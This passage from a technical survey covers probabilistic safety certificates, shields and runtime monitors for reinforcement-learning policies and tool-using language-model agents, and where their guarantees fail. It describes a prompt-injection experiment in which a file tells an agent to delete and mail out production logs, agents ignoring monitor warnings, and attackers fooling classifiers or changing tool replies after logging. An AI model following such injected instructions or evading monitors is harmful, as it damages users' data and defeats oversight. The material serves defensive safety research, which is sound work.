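The second rule ensures that the policy always has a permitted choice. In the running example, the lowest possible β is about 0.005 in s and 0.103 in f. Interval iteration finds β before training starts, and it has to satisfy the one-action version of the certificate inequality. (The pseudocode in the paper defines β with a maximum over policies, but the text and the proofs need the minimum.)

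Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every memoryless policy in the extended model keeps harm within the limit set for the start state. They also prove that the best shielded policy earns as much reward as the best policy within the limit if β is exact, and nearly as much if β is a close approximation, provided some policy has risk strictly below the limit in the latter case.

They trained policies with PPO in six simulated environments, with limits on the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.05. In one, an agent has to cross a bridge over lava, and each move has a 4% chance of going in a different, random direction. The largest environment is a version of Pac-Man with one ghost. Its safety model ignores the coins, which don't affect whether the ghost catches the player, and still has more than 100,000 states.

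The shielded policies stayed within the limit in every environment, during and after training. They earned almost the maximum reward in the bridge tasks and two tasks with bombs on a grid. Training usually took slightly longer than with unshielded PPO, and much longer in the bridge tasks, where the direct route is too dangerous. Two other safe-learning algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, also seemed to learn the constraint but earned clearly less reward.

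The limit on the probability of harm during training applies to each episode, so a thousand episodes with a limit of 0.01 could still include about ten cases of harm. For a robot that learns in the real world, the limit must therefore depend on how long training will last.

A shield works with a network of any size and remains valid after retraining. But it requires the system's current state in the safety model as input. If a second neural network estimates that state from camera images, its errors can cause the shield to allow unsafe actions. Every action must also pass through the shield, so the shield's code and random number generator become part of the trusted base.

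The shield also needs the correct transition probabilities for everything that affects safety, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. If "fast" led to a fault with probability 0.4 instead of the assumed 0.3, a policy the shield allows could cause harm with probability 0.024, above the 0.02 limit.

Later work relaxes this assumption. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the possible transitions are known and estimates their probabilities during training. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses earlier data to learn a model with a range of possible dynamics, then computes a shield from that model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) does without a complete model and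 trains a network to estimate whether a sequence of actions will end safely. This made training considerably safer in navigation tests, but a learned estimate of the risk isn't an upper bound on it.

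## What a bound is worth when the model comes from data or the policy is simplified

A certificate assumes that the probabilities in its model are correct. In practice, they are often estimates from recorded runs, so the bound on the probability of harm has to account for the estimation error. Developers may also replace a network with a simpler policy that is easier to analyse, and the bound must then account for the difference between the two.

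### From counts to an interval

Suppose the developer of the running example can't analyse the network but can watch it over 1,000 independent runs. Each run visits s once, because the learned policy never returns to it, and the network picks "fast" on 100 of the 1,000 visits. The obvious estimate of the probability of "fast" in s is 0.1, but a network that picks "fast" with probability 0.11 would produce a count of 100 or lower about one time in six.

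The Clopper–Pearson interval contains every probability that fits the count reasonably well. At the 95% level, it allows 2.5% for error on each side:

- The upper end is the probability at which a count of 100 or lower has a 2.5% chance. Here that is 0.1203.
- The lower end is the probability at which a count of 100 or higher has a 2.5% chance. Here that is 0.0821.

As a formula, the upper end u for k occurrences in n trials solves

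Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i)·uⁱ·(1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. The upper end falls below the true probability only if the count is so low that a count that low or lower had a chance of less than 2.5%. That happens in at most 2.5% of data sets. The same argument covers the lower end, and it works for any number of trials.

If the policy picks "fast" with probability p and always overrides, the probability of harm is 0.01 + 0.05·p. The upper end of the interval for p limits this to about 0.0160, and the true value is 0.015. Only the upper end matters, so the developer could put the whole 5% on that side, which lowers the limit on p to 0.117 and the limit on harm to about 0.0159.

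Hoeffding's inequality is a simpler formula but gives a wider interval, from 0.057 to 0.143. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) uses Clopper–Pearson intervals in all its experiments because they are typically tighter.

A checker can verify the interval without a statistics library. It substitutes the claimed upper end into the sum, using exact fractions, and accepts if the result is at most 0.025. But it can't confirm that the runs were independent, that nobody left out inconvenient ones, or that they came from the system now in use.

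### The two probabilities in the claim

The claim is now that, with confidence 95%, harm has probability at most 0.016. The 0.016 refers to runs of the system, and the 95% refers to data sets. If many developers each watched this network for 1,000 runs and computed a limit in this way, about 95% of them or more would get a correct limit. Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, put one probability inside the other. Written for harm instead of success, their statement is

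P_data( P_run(harm) ≤ λ ) ≥ 1 − β.

Chance variation between runs averages out, so a thousand runs with a true risk of 0.016 each cause harm about 16 times. But an unlucky data set gives a false bound, and more runs don't average out that error because the same bound applies to every run of every copy of the system.

A 95% confidence level also doesn't mean that 95% of approved systems meet their limit. Suppose 1,000 developers submit systems whose true risk is slightly above the permitted limit of 0.02. Up to about 50 of them would likely get data that, by chance, makes their system look acceptable. If nobody else applied, every approved system would exceed the limit.

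### Making all the intervals hold at once

Usually the environment's probabilities are unknown too. A certificate for an interval MDP then proves that harm has probability at most λ if every true probability lies in its interval, so the confidence statement has to cover all the intervals together. The standard tool is the union bound: the chance that at least one interval fails to contain its true probability is at most the sum of the separate chances, even if the errors aren't independent. With n intervals, allowing each an error probability of β/n keeps the overall chance of error to at most β.

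The learned policy's risk in the running example depends on four numbers. For a joint confidence of 95%, each upper limit needs a confidence of 98.75%:

| Quantity | Observed | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| "fast" in s | 100 of 1,000 | 0.123 |
| fault after "cautious" | 50 of 1,000 | 0.068 |
| fault after "fast" | 300 of 1,000 | 0.334 |
| harm after "override" | 200 of 1,000 | 0.230 |

The upper bound on the probability of harm is (0.877·0.068 + 0.123·0.334)·0.230, or about 0.023. A developer who has promised at most 0.02 can't certify that with this data, although the true probability is 0.015. Ten times as many observations would lower the bound to about 0.017.

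Testers can certify this particular policy with less work by counting cases of harm directly. The policy reaches f in only 7.5% of runs, so collecting 1,000 overrides takes about 13,000 runs. Those runs would contain about 200 cases of harm, and applying Clopper–Pearson to that count gives a limit of about 0.017. The model is worth the extra work when the claim has to cover policies that haven't run yet, or when testers can collect data about each part separately.

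*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the usual procedure as repeating three steps: sample the system and count the transitions, turn the counts into an interval MDP, and solve it. A developer who recomputes the limit after every thousand runs, and stops as soon as it is low enough, risks a false limit each time. If the risk is 5% at each of ten looks, the chance of at least one false limit could be as high as 50%. Dividing β among the planned looks keeps the total risk within β. The paper instead adapts the classical intervals so that they hold for a whole stream of samples, however long.

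An unlimited horizon is harder, because a transition that has never appeared may still exist. In *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) give "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantees, which hold with a stated confidence. Their method requires either the list of possible transitions or a lower bound on the probability of any transition that exists. If every existing transition has probability at least 0.01, then 300 visits without a given transition are enough to rule it out with 95% confidence. According to Ashok and colleagues, earlier PAC methods could need longer than the age of the universe for a handful of states, while theirs often gave reasonably precise results within minutes. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) still called the statistics in the best algorithms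 "quite naive" and proposed tighter intervals, some of which use what is known about the MDP.

In *Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters*, Maaz and Chan (2025) take transition probabilities from a fitted model, such as a regression on patient data, and find the worst case over a range of inputs. The result holds for the fitted model. A bound for real patients would also need a term for the error in fitting, which their formulation does not include.

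### The cost of rare harm

If harm never occurs in M trials, the Clopper–Pearson sum has only one term. With the whole error β on the upper side, the limit u solves

(1 − u)ᴹ = β.

For u = 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.05, M is ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 10⁻⁶), or about three million. The trials must be independent. A single failure among them raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. With Hoeffding's inequality, the same claim would take about 1.5 trillion trials without failure.

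Raising the confidence increases M much less than lowering the limit does. Dividing β by 10,000, as a union bound over 10,000 intervals requires, raises M from three million to about twelve million, whereas dividing u by 10,000 raises it to 30 billion.

A model can reduce the number of trials needed if harm takes several unlikely events in a row. Suppose harm requires a first safeguard and then a second one to fail, and each should fail with probability at most 0.001. About 3,700 trials of each without failure establish both limits with joint confidence 95%, and multiplying the limits bounds the probability of harm at 10⁻⁶. This takes about 7,400 trials, while testing the whole system directly would take about three million. But testers must be able to start the system at the point where the first safeguard has just failed, and the second safeguard's chance of failing must depend only on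 the state recorded in the model. If whatever defeated the first safeguard also weakens the second, multiplying the two limits understates the risk.

### What an average over a cell hides

When states are merged into a cell, samples from that cell measure an average over the states the runs passed through, and this average can be wrong for all of them. Suppose a cell contains two starting states, one that always leads to harm and one that never does. If half the recorded runs begin in each, the averaged model gives both a harm probability of 0.5.

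More data makes this worse in one respect, because the interval narrows around the wrong value. After 1,000 runs with 500 cases of harm, the 95% interval is 0.469 to 0.531, which excludes both true values, 0 and 1. The estimate of 0.5 is correct if the starting state is drawn at random in the same proportions as in the data, but for a customer whose system always starts in the bad state, the probability of harm is 1.

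Even with the right proportions, averaging over a cell can give the wrong probability of harm if the system passes through the cell more than once. Suppose harm occurs when two consecutive checks fail. In half of all systems both checks always fail, and in the other half neither does. The true probability of harm for a randomly chosen system is 0.5. A model that merges the two kinds treats the checks as independent, each with a failure probability of 0.5, and therefore gives 0.25.

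The merged process no longer has the Markov property, which means that the future depends on the past only through the present state. It lost the property because the result of the first check reveals which kind of system is running, and the cell doesn't record it. One remedy is to add the missing information to the state. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) does this for a control problem in which the right decision depends on the costs so far. It adds the running total to the state, which makes the problem Markov again.

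When the missing information is the exact position within a cell, one option is to bound the error. Schmid and colleagues give every state in a cell the transition probabilities of one representative state. They prove that the probability of staying safe for N steps may then be lower than calculated by up to

N·h·V·Δ.

Here h limits how fast the probability density of the next state changes with the present state, V is roughly the size of the safe region when the grid is regular, and Δ is the diameter of a cell. The allowance shrinks as the cells get smaller. The test vehicle moves for 15 steps in a 10 × 10 area, with cells 0.2 wide and position noise of variance 0.025. For these values the formula still gives an allowance in the thousands, and any allowance above 1 is useless. The evidence that these policies are safe therefore comes from 1,000 simulated runs of each.

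The alternative to an average is to use the highest and lowest probabilities over the cell, as in the cell models for neural policies. If the dynamics are unknown, those extremes also have to come from samples.

### Worst cases from samples

Nazeri and colleagues use a known Lipschitz constant L for the dynamics, so under the same random disturbance, two states a distance d apart lead to next states at most L·d apart. A recorded transition from one state in a cell therefore limits where every other state in the cell could go under the same disturbance.

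1. Record many transitions from the cell under one control input.
2. Around each landing point, draw a ball large enough to contain every point where the same disturbance could have taken any other state in the cell.
3. For each target region, count the balls that lie entirely inside it and the balls that touch it.
4. Compute the lower Clopper–Pearson limit from the smaller count and the upper limit from the larger one.

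If 40 of 1,000 balls lie inside the unsafe region and 75 touch it, the 95% interval is about 0.029 to 0.093. This interval holds for every state in the cell, no matter how the samples were spread.

Nazeri and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that has to reach a parking space while avoiding obstacles, with no time limit. They used 200 million transitions for only 144 cells, each divided into nine parts, or about 1,300 transitions for each combination of part and control input. Without this division, the balls were so large that the guarantee was vacuous. The final model has 8,199 transitions, and each interval has an error probability of 0.05/10,000, so they state an overall confidence of at least 95%.

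That count seems too low. The method uses the same data to choose a control input for each part of a cell, and the union bound doesn't include the intervals of the rejected inputs. A strict analysis would include them or use fresh data after the choice. The correction should widen the intervals only moderately, because their width grows slowly as the required confidence rises.

*DARSY* turns the approach into a general tool and avoids this problem by keeping every control input as an action and dividing the error among all the intervals. It needs a Lipschitz constant and a simulator that it can reset to any chosen state. Its benchmarks use an overall confidence of 99.9% and up to 100,000 samples for each cell and action. The tool reports a lower limit on the probability of success, which implies these upper limits on failure:

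| Task | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples | 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping four room temperatures in range | 0.383 | 0.042 | 0.005 |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 0.945 | 0.230 | 0.026 |
| Steering a vehicle with three state variables to a target | 0.644 | 0.082 | 0.009 |
| Bringing one temperature to a target | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Failure here includes never reaching the target. In the last task, adding limits on the probability of reaching whole groups of cells lowers the final bound from 1 to 0.262.

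In the hill task, nearly all of the stated risk seems to come from the limited data. A Clopper–Pearson interval never has an upper limit of zero, and the model has about 32 million intervals that share a total error probability of 0.001. After 1,000 samples, a next cell that no sample reached still has an upper limit of about 0.025, so an adversary could spread the whole probability over 41 such cells.

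To prevent this, the tool uses a first batch of samples to find the plausible next cells and a second, independent batch to compute the intervals for those cells. It treats everything else as a single failure state. If no sample leads to that state, the upper limit on the probability of reaching it is about 0.0025 per step with 10,000 samples and 0.00025 with 100,000. Over about 105 steps, these per-step limits alone compound to 0.23 and 0.026, which match the limits in the table. The car reached the top in all 1,000 simulated runs.

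The best result in that task took about 75 billion simulated transitions. A real car making one transition per second would need more than 2,000 years to produce them. A simulator can produce them in minutes, but the confidence statement then applies to the simulator rather than the car. Both methods also design their own controller, so certifying an existing neural policy this way would require bounds on the actions the network outputs in each cell.

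### Unlimited time with unknown noise

*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) needs far fewer samples because it assumes more. The dynamics must be known exactly, with only the distribution of the random disturbance unknown. The disturbance must stay within a known bounded set and be able to come arbitrarily close to any point in it. The method also needs samples of the disturbance itself, which Nazeri and colleagues consider unrealistic when the dynamics are unknown.

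The method has two parts. It first looks for a robust invariant set, a region that the system can't leave under any permitted disturbance. Then it uses samples to show that the system probably reaches this region within K steps without becoming unsafe on the way. If each step goes as planned with probability at least 1 − ε, the system stays safe forever with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. The required number of samples is

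M ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/δ) + m),

where 1 − δ is the confidence and m is the number of coefficients in the polynomial that guides the proof. Their implementation needs one more unknown, so it replaces m by m + 1.

Wu and colleagues prove that the system eventually becomes unsafe with probability 1 from every starting state unless there is a safe region that no sequence of disturbances can push it out of. Checking for such a region is therefore an early test of claims about unlimited time. If there is none, no amount of data can guarantee a positive probability of staying safe forever.

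In one two-dimensional example with ε = 0.03, δ = 0.001 and K = 2, the certified probability of staying safe forever from a particular starting point is 0.9409, which limits the probability of harm to about 0.059. For starting states that need 15 steps, the certified probability drops to 0.63. If the degree-four polynomial has all 15 coefficients, the formula requires about 1,500 samples. Lowering the limit on harm to 10⁻⁴ for two steps would require over 900,000 samples, and each sample adds a constraint to the optimisation problem. The computation already took three minutes with ε = 0.03.

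### Replacing the policy by a simpler one

A decision tree picks an action by applying a series of simple tests, such as whether a speed is above some threshold. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that trains a decision tree to imitate a neural policy. The trees achieved perfect reward on the paper's tasks, and verifying them scaled orders of magnitude better than verifying neural networks. In a toy version of Pong, the analysis found a case in which the tree loses the ball, and making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem.

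A proof about the tree is enough if the developer deploys the tree, but if the developer deploys the network, the proof has to allow for the difference between them. The usual measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions in the same state. If the tree picks "fast" in state s with probability 0.1 and the network picks it with probability 0.101, the distance in s is 0.001.

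Suppose the distance is at most ε in every state. Then the probabilities of harm within H steps differ by at most Hε. The proof runs both policies side by side and links their random choices, a technique called coupling:

1. In any state, the action probabilities of the two policies overlap by at least 1 − ε. Draw one action for both from the overlap with that probability, and otherwise draw each policy's action from what remains of its own distribution. Each policy still picks every action with the correct probability, and the two actions differ with probability at most ε.
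2. Start both systems in the same state. As long as their actions agree, give them the same random next state too, so they follow the same path.
3. The chance that the first disagreement occurs at a given step is at most ε. The chance of any disagreement within H steps is therefore at most Hε.
4. If the policies never disagree, either both cause harm or neither does. The two probabilities of harm can differ only by the chance of a disagreement.

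With ε = 0.001 and H = 50, the allowance is 0.05. If the tree has a certified limit of 0.015, the network's limit is 0.065. The allowance is more than three times the tree's limit. To keep the allowance to a tenth of the tree's limit, ε would have to be at most 0.00003.

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) states the same bound. In its example, ε = 0.021 and H = 200, so the allowance is 4.2, which the paper calls vacuous.

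The formula can't be improved without knowledge of the environment. If every disagreement immediately caused harm, the allowance of 0.05 would be almost exact, since 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ is 0.049. In most systems a single odd action does much less damage, so the allowance is far too large. If a model of the environment is available, it is better to assume that an adversary can shift up to ε of probability between actions in each state. In the running example, the adversary raises "fast" from 0.1 to 0.101 and leaves "override" unchanged. The vector z(s) = 0.01505, z(f) = 0.2 then bounds the network's probability of harm over any number of steps.

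Both methods need a value of ε that holds in every state the system can reach, and a comparison on test data doesn't provide one. If neither policy randomises, the distance in any one state is either 0 or 1, so a figure such as 0.021 can only be an average. That average can be small even when the policies disagree in a state that matters for safety, if few of the test records come from that state. Suppose a test set for the running example has 998 records from s and 2 from f. The tree matches the network in s but always retries in f, where the network overrides, so the measured disagreement is 0.002. Within two steps the tree causes harm with probability 0.0075. Adding an allowance of 2·0.002 gives a limit of 0.0115, which is below the network's true risk of 0.015.

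The coupling proof also works with the expected number of disagreements per run, provided the runs come from one of the two policies in the environment where the network will be used. In the example, that number is 0.075, and adding it to 0.0075 gives a valid limit on the probability of harm. But anyone who collects such runs with the network can count harm directly. If none of 3,000 runs contains a disagreement, then with 95% confidence at most 0.1% of all runs do. The same calculation gives a limit of 0.1% on harm if none of those runs contains harm, and it doesn't require a tree.

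In the simulations in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, the network's results on safety properties were within 0.6 percentage points of the tree's over 10,000 episodes with five random seeds. This is useful evidence, but it comes from testing the network, and a difference of 0.006 would still be two fifths of a limit of 0.015.

Finding an ε that holds for every state requires analyzing the network over whole regions. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) studies a collision-avoidance system in which a network approximates a large table of advice telling pilots to climb or descend. A plot of the network's advice against the table's shows only subtle differences, but it covers finitely many points, and the network could give different advice from the table between them. The paper therefore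 uses a network verifier on each cell and builds a cell model from the results. This model bounds the network's risk without assuming that the network matches the table.

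## Applying the method to language-model agents

A language-model agent reads a task, calls a tool such as "read file" or "send email", reads the reply, and repeats this until it stops. Its next call can depend on everything in the conversation so far, so the state is the whole text, and almost no text occurs twice. Network verifiers that work poorly with seven state variables can't bound what a large language model will do across a set of texts. No one has exact transition probabilities for a mail server or a colleague who approves requests, either.

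The usual solution is to replace the text with predicates, which are yes-or-no facts that people choose for the application. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) uses four predicates for an agent in a simulated file system: whether it is in a protected directory, whether it can write there, whether it has confirmation for the change, and whether it has issued a destructive call. A transcript of any length then becomes one of 16 combinations. Each combination is a cell, and all transcripts in the same cell count as the same state.

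### A Markov chain learned from traces

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) runs the agent, translates each step into predicates, and counts how often one combination of predicate values follows another. For a household robot, the predicates might record whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for ten minutes. The counts give a Markov chain whose states are these combinations. *ProbGuard* adds 1 to the count of every transition that the rules of the domain allow, so that unseen transitions aren't treated as impossible. The model checker PRISM then computes the probability that the agent will stay safe starting from each state. If this probability falls below a threshold θ while the agent is working, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

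The chain mixes the agent's choices with the environment's responses, so any claim based on it applies to this policy as sampled. In theory, with enough traces, the computed probability is within ε of the true one with confidence 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the household tasks need between 530 and 100,000 traces. Wang and colleagues used 30 per task and say they were testing usefulness, not certifying the models. Even the full number of traces would not support a limit of 0.02, because the true risk could still be 0.1 when the computed risk is 0.

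Adding 1 to each count can still leave the estimated probability of harm too low. If a state has four possible successors, one of them harmful, and none of 30 visits led to harm, the estimate is 1/34, or about 0.03, but the 95% upper confidence bound is 0.095.

The household agent ran on GPT-4o-mini:

| Response to a warning | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| no monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
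| stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warn in the prompt | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The monitor clearly helps, but setting θ = 0.9 doesn't limit the probability of harm to 0.1. With warnings in the prompt, 14.1% of runs still ended unsafely, because the agent can ignore them.

Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor on Apollo, a driving system that doesn't use a language model. At θ = 0.3, the monitor raised no alarms on safe runs and gave between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds of warning before a violation. At θ = 0.7, the longest warning rose to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor raised an alarm on every safe run.

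Wang and colleagues publish the learned chains, so an outsider can use a value vector to certify the probability of harm in any of them. With the transition counts, the outsider could also test the sample-size condition. Neither check can show that the chain describes the agent.

### An instruction hidden in a file

One of Baheri and Wei's experiments shows what such a chain can miss. A small language model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, has to make an authorised change in the file system. In 39 of 150 runs, the first file it reads contains a prompt injection, here an instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without a filter, the attack succeeded in 31 of those 39 runs, and the model caused no harm in the 111 runs without the injected instruction.

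None of the four predicates records whether the file contained the instruction. A chain learned from these runs would therefore average over runs with and without it, and put the probability of harm after the first read at about 31/150, or 0.21. The observed rates were 0.79 with the instruction and 0 without it. The next abstract state thus depends on an earlier message as well as the present state, which does not include that message. If attackers targeted every run, the risk would be 0.79, although neither the model nor its own prompt had changed.

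A predicate for "the text contains a hostile instruction" would repair the Markov chain only if some program could recognise every such instruction. The hidden instruction makes a "delete" call more likely, but it doesn't change what "delete" does to the file system. Baheri and Wei therefore replace the chain with an MDP, in which they estimate the effects of each call from logs and assume the worst about which calls the agent makes.

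### A worst case over every permitted call

Baheri and Wei's filter is a shield that lists the permitted calls for each abstract state. It always permits "halt", which hands control to a person. The claim covers every policy that acts through the filter, including one that remembers the whole conversation. It rests on these assumptions:

- The next abstract state depends only on the current one and the call, whichever agent makes the call.
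- Harm is permanent, and halting is always possible and safe.
- For each state and call, people can list every possible next state, though not the probabilities.

The calculation has to allow for the fact that an agent produced the logs, so the number of visits to a state may depend on earlier outcomes. Baheri and Wei therefore fix a sample size n for each pair of state and call before anyone looks at the data, and use exactly the first n outcomes. If a pair has k ≥ 2 possible next states, the adversary may choose any distribution on them whose absolute differences from the observed frequencies add up to at most

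β = √((2/n)·ln((2ᵏ − 2)·R/δ)),

where R is the number of such pairs and 1 − δ is the joint confidence. In effect, the adversary can move a probability of β/2 from the best outcomes to the worst. If a pair has fewer than n observations, the adversary may choose any distribution on the listed outcomes.

In the running example, suppose the logs show harm after 200 of 1,000 overrides. With R = 4 and δ = 0.05, β is about 0.10, so the adversary can raise the probability of harm from 0.20 to 0.25. The Clopper–Pearson limit from the same data was 0.23. The rest of the method is the limited-horizon calculation, which uses one value vector for each number of remaining calls.

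On a small grid where the true probabilities are known, the method used 12,000 logged runs to certify a limit of 0.072 on the probability of harm over 16 steps. The exact worst case was 0.009. With ten times as many runs, the limit for the same filter fell to 0.023. In another test, with 100 new datasets at each of two sizes, the true worst case never exceeded the certified limit.

The file-system test is closer to real use. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never took a harmful route. A filter that used the observed frequencies as probabilities assigned the unseen hazards a probability of 0, so it certified zero risk and forbade nothing. With this filter in place, an adversarial agent caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter treats unseen calls as potentially harmful. It forbade only 4.2% of state-call pairs, and the adversarial agent caused no harm.

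They then put the scripted agent and six language-model agents behind that filter, for 150 runs each. No run ended in harm. The 7-billion-parameter model completed 55.3% of its tasks with or without the filter. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 3.3% to 38.7% because, when the filter blocked a premature attempt to change permissions and prompted it to choose again, it often went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

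The certified limit in this test was also 0.00, most likely because the permitted calls cannot lead to harm through any of the listed outcomes. If so, the limit depends more on the lists of outcomes than on the 4,000 runs. The guarantee does not hold if a list omits a possible outcome, such as a file write triggering a script that deletes other files.

This system fits the certificate scheme best of the three. An outsider given the counts, sample sizes, outcome lists, filter and value vectors can recompute every β, rounding up, and check every inequality. But the outsider can't tell from these files whether the logs are genuine, whether someone chose the sample sizes after seeing the data, or whether the predicates are good enough.

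### A missing predicate

Baheri and Wei's first assumption holds despite the hidden instruction, but it can fail if an earlier message changes what a later call does. For example, confirmation authorises a later write to the protected directory that would otherwise be harmful.

Suppose the designers had left out the predicate for confirmation. The scripted agent writes to that directory only after confirmation, so the logs would contain thousands of harmless writes. Because confirmed and unconfirmed situations would be merged, those writes would count as evidence that unconfirmed writes are safe too. The adversary could then move a probability of only about 0.03 to harm, even though an unconfirmed write causes harm. With the predicate, an unconfirmed write is a distinct call that never appears in the logs, and the filter can block it.

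Baheri and Wei test for such gaps by checking whether the outcome of a call still depends on the abstract state before the current one. With all four predicates, they found no dependence in any of the 15 pairs that had enough data. After they removed the confirmation predicate, they found dependence in 4 of 7 pairs. But the test covers only one step back and only pairs that occur in the logs. They say it can refute a set of predicates but never certify one.

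Small violations raise the certified limit by a bounded amount. If the outcome distributions for two histories in the same abstract state never differ by more than η in total, the limit over T calls rises by at most Tη/2. The file-system tasks allow ten calls, so the difference of 0.18 measured without confirmation could add 0.9. Even the 0.08 measured with all four predicates, which is no more than chance would produce, could add 0.4. Keeping the increase to 0.02 requires η ≤ 0.004, and by the formula for β, measuring a difference that small would take on the order of a million observations per history.

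### Uncertain facts in a single run

The filter described so far needs the truth value of each predicate, but in practice it may have only a classifier's estimate of whether a file contains private data. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a run has broken a rule when the facts are uncertain and may be correlated in unknown ways.

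In their example, an agent redacts file A, joins it to file B, and tries to mail the result to an outside firm. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. Mailing the result leaks data if B is sensitive, or if A is sensitive and the redaction failed. If the three facts were independent, the probability of a leak would be 0.272.

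The three facts may not be independent, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a linear program whose unknowns are the probabilities of each combination of true and false facts. The program maximizes the probability of a leak over all joint distributions that match the three given probabilities. The maximum is 0.3. The dual solution gives a one-line proof of this bound. Every leak requires either a failed redaction or a sensitive file B, so the probability of a leak is at most 0.1 + 0.2.

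Correlation between failures matters more when the same safeguard is run repeatedly, because a redaction tool that misses a name on the first run will probably miss it on the second.

The linear program doubles in size with each additional fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues keep only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts, to get an answer while the agent waits. For 30 facts, this leaves fewer than 500 numbers instead of about a billion. A semidefinite program then finds the highest probability of a violation among all tables of these numbers that meet certain necessary conditions. The result can't be too low, because every real joint distribution produces a table that meets the conditions, but it can be too high, because some tables that meet them belong to no real distribution.

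The tests used 197 runs of shell commands and 377 runs of tool-using agents, with thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The monitor blocked every run whose exact limit was over the threshold, and at least 98% of its blocks were correct. It took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. Sampling the facts as if they were independent missed up to 40% of the runs that should have been blocked. However, the linear program supplied the correct answers for these tests, and the classifier and failure probabilities were random numbers. The results therefore show that the monitor approximates the slower linear program well, but not how many real leaks the monitor would stop.

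The bound applies to one run up to the proposed call, and it holds whichever policy made the earlier calls, provided the agent's choices don't depend on the uncertain facts. Suppose the agent follows a hidden instruction to send a file only if names are still visible after redaction. Even if redaction fails only one time in ten, every file the agent sends is a leak. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that tools fail independently of what an attacker does, but an attacker can still act on the failures under that assumption.

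An outsider could check the bound from the list of facts, the rules that connect them, and a dual solution. The monitor would have to export that dual solution, with its numbers rounded so that the inequalities hold exactly. The failure rates need separate evidence, such as test results for the redaction tool.

The bound weakens as an agent's runs get longer. If an agent merges 50 files that are each sensitive with probability 0.02, the worst-case probability that at least one is sensitive is 1, compared with 0.64 if they are independent. Solko-Breslin and colleagues name this as their main limitation and attribute it to assuming nothing about correlation.

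### When the estimates expire

Developers replace language models every few months, and a new model can behave very differently on the same tasks. Without the filter, Baheri and Wei's seven agents ranged from never causing harm to causing it in 84.7% of runs, so a Markov chain learned from one agent could not be relied on for another.

Wang and colleagues call their monitor policy-agnostic, meaning that the method can learn a chain for any agent. A chain learned for one agent may not remain valid if that agent changes. They collect traces before deployment and don't update them while the monitor runs, though they list online updates as future work. A new model, a reworded prompt or a different mix of tasks therefore requires new traces. The monitor's own warnings also change the prompt, and with it the behaviour that the chain describes. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that an inadequate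 set of predicates can bias the estimates in ways that their statistical guarantee doesn't cover.

Baheri and Wei argue that the certificate applies to the interface, so it still holds when the model or prompt changes, as long as the environment, interface, permissions, predicates and definition of harm stay the same. An update to the file system or one extra permission can invalidate the certificate.

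People in the environment are a harder problem. In the simulation, each "read" call has a 0.5 probability of getting confirmation, whichever agent makes it. A real colleague may agree more often when a more persuasive model asks. The probabilities would then depend on the wording of the request as well as the type of call.

Attackers can also change the replies that tools return. A hostile website might behave normally while the developer collects logs and differently afterwards. The observed frequencies then don't predict future replies, although the list of possible replies may still be complete. For such calls it would be safer to ignore the frequencies and let the adversary choose any reply from the list, as the method already does for calls with too little data.

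According to Solko-Breslin and colleagues, the measured failure rates still apply if the agent is replaced, but not if the classifier is replaced or has to judge an unfamiliar kind of document. An attacker can also write text designed to fool the classifier. They consider it reasonable to assume that the rates still apply if the classifier sees only trusted input, or if its training has made it robust to such text. They treat testing either condition as outside the scope of their paper.

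### What remains undone

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. Their main search ended in May 2026, too early for the other two systems. The study by Wang and colleagues was the only one of the 38 to use probabilistic model checking. The survey rates the certainty of its early-warning result as very low, because the evidence comes from one study in two narrow domains. (The survey also gives the household agent's completion rate with warnings as 80.4%. That is its share of the unmonitored agent's rate, and the actual figure is 47.7%.)

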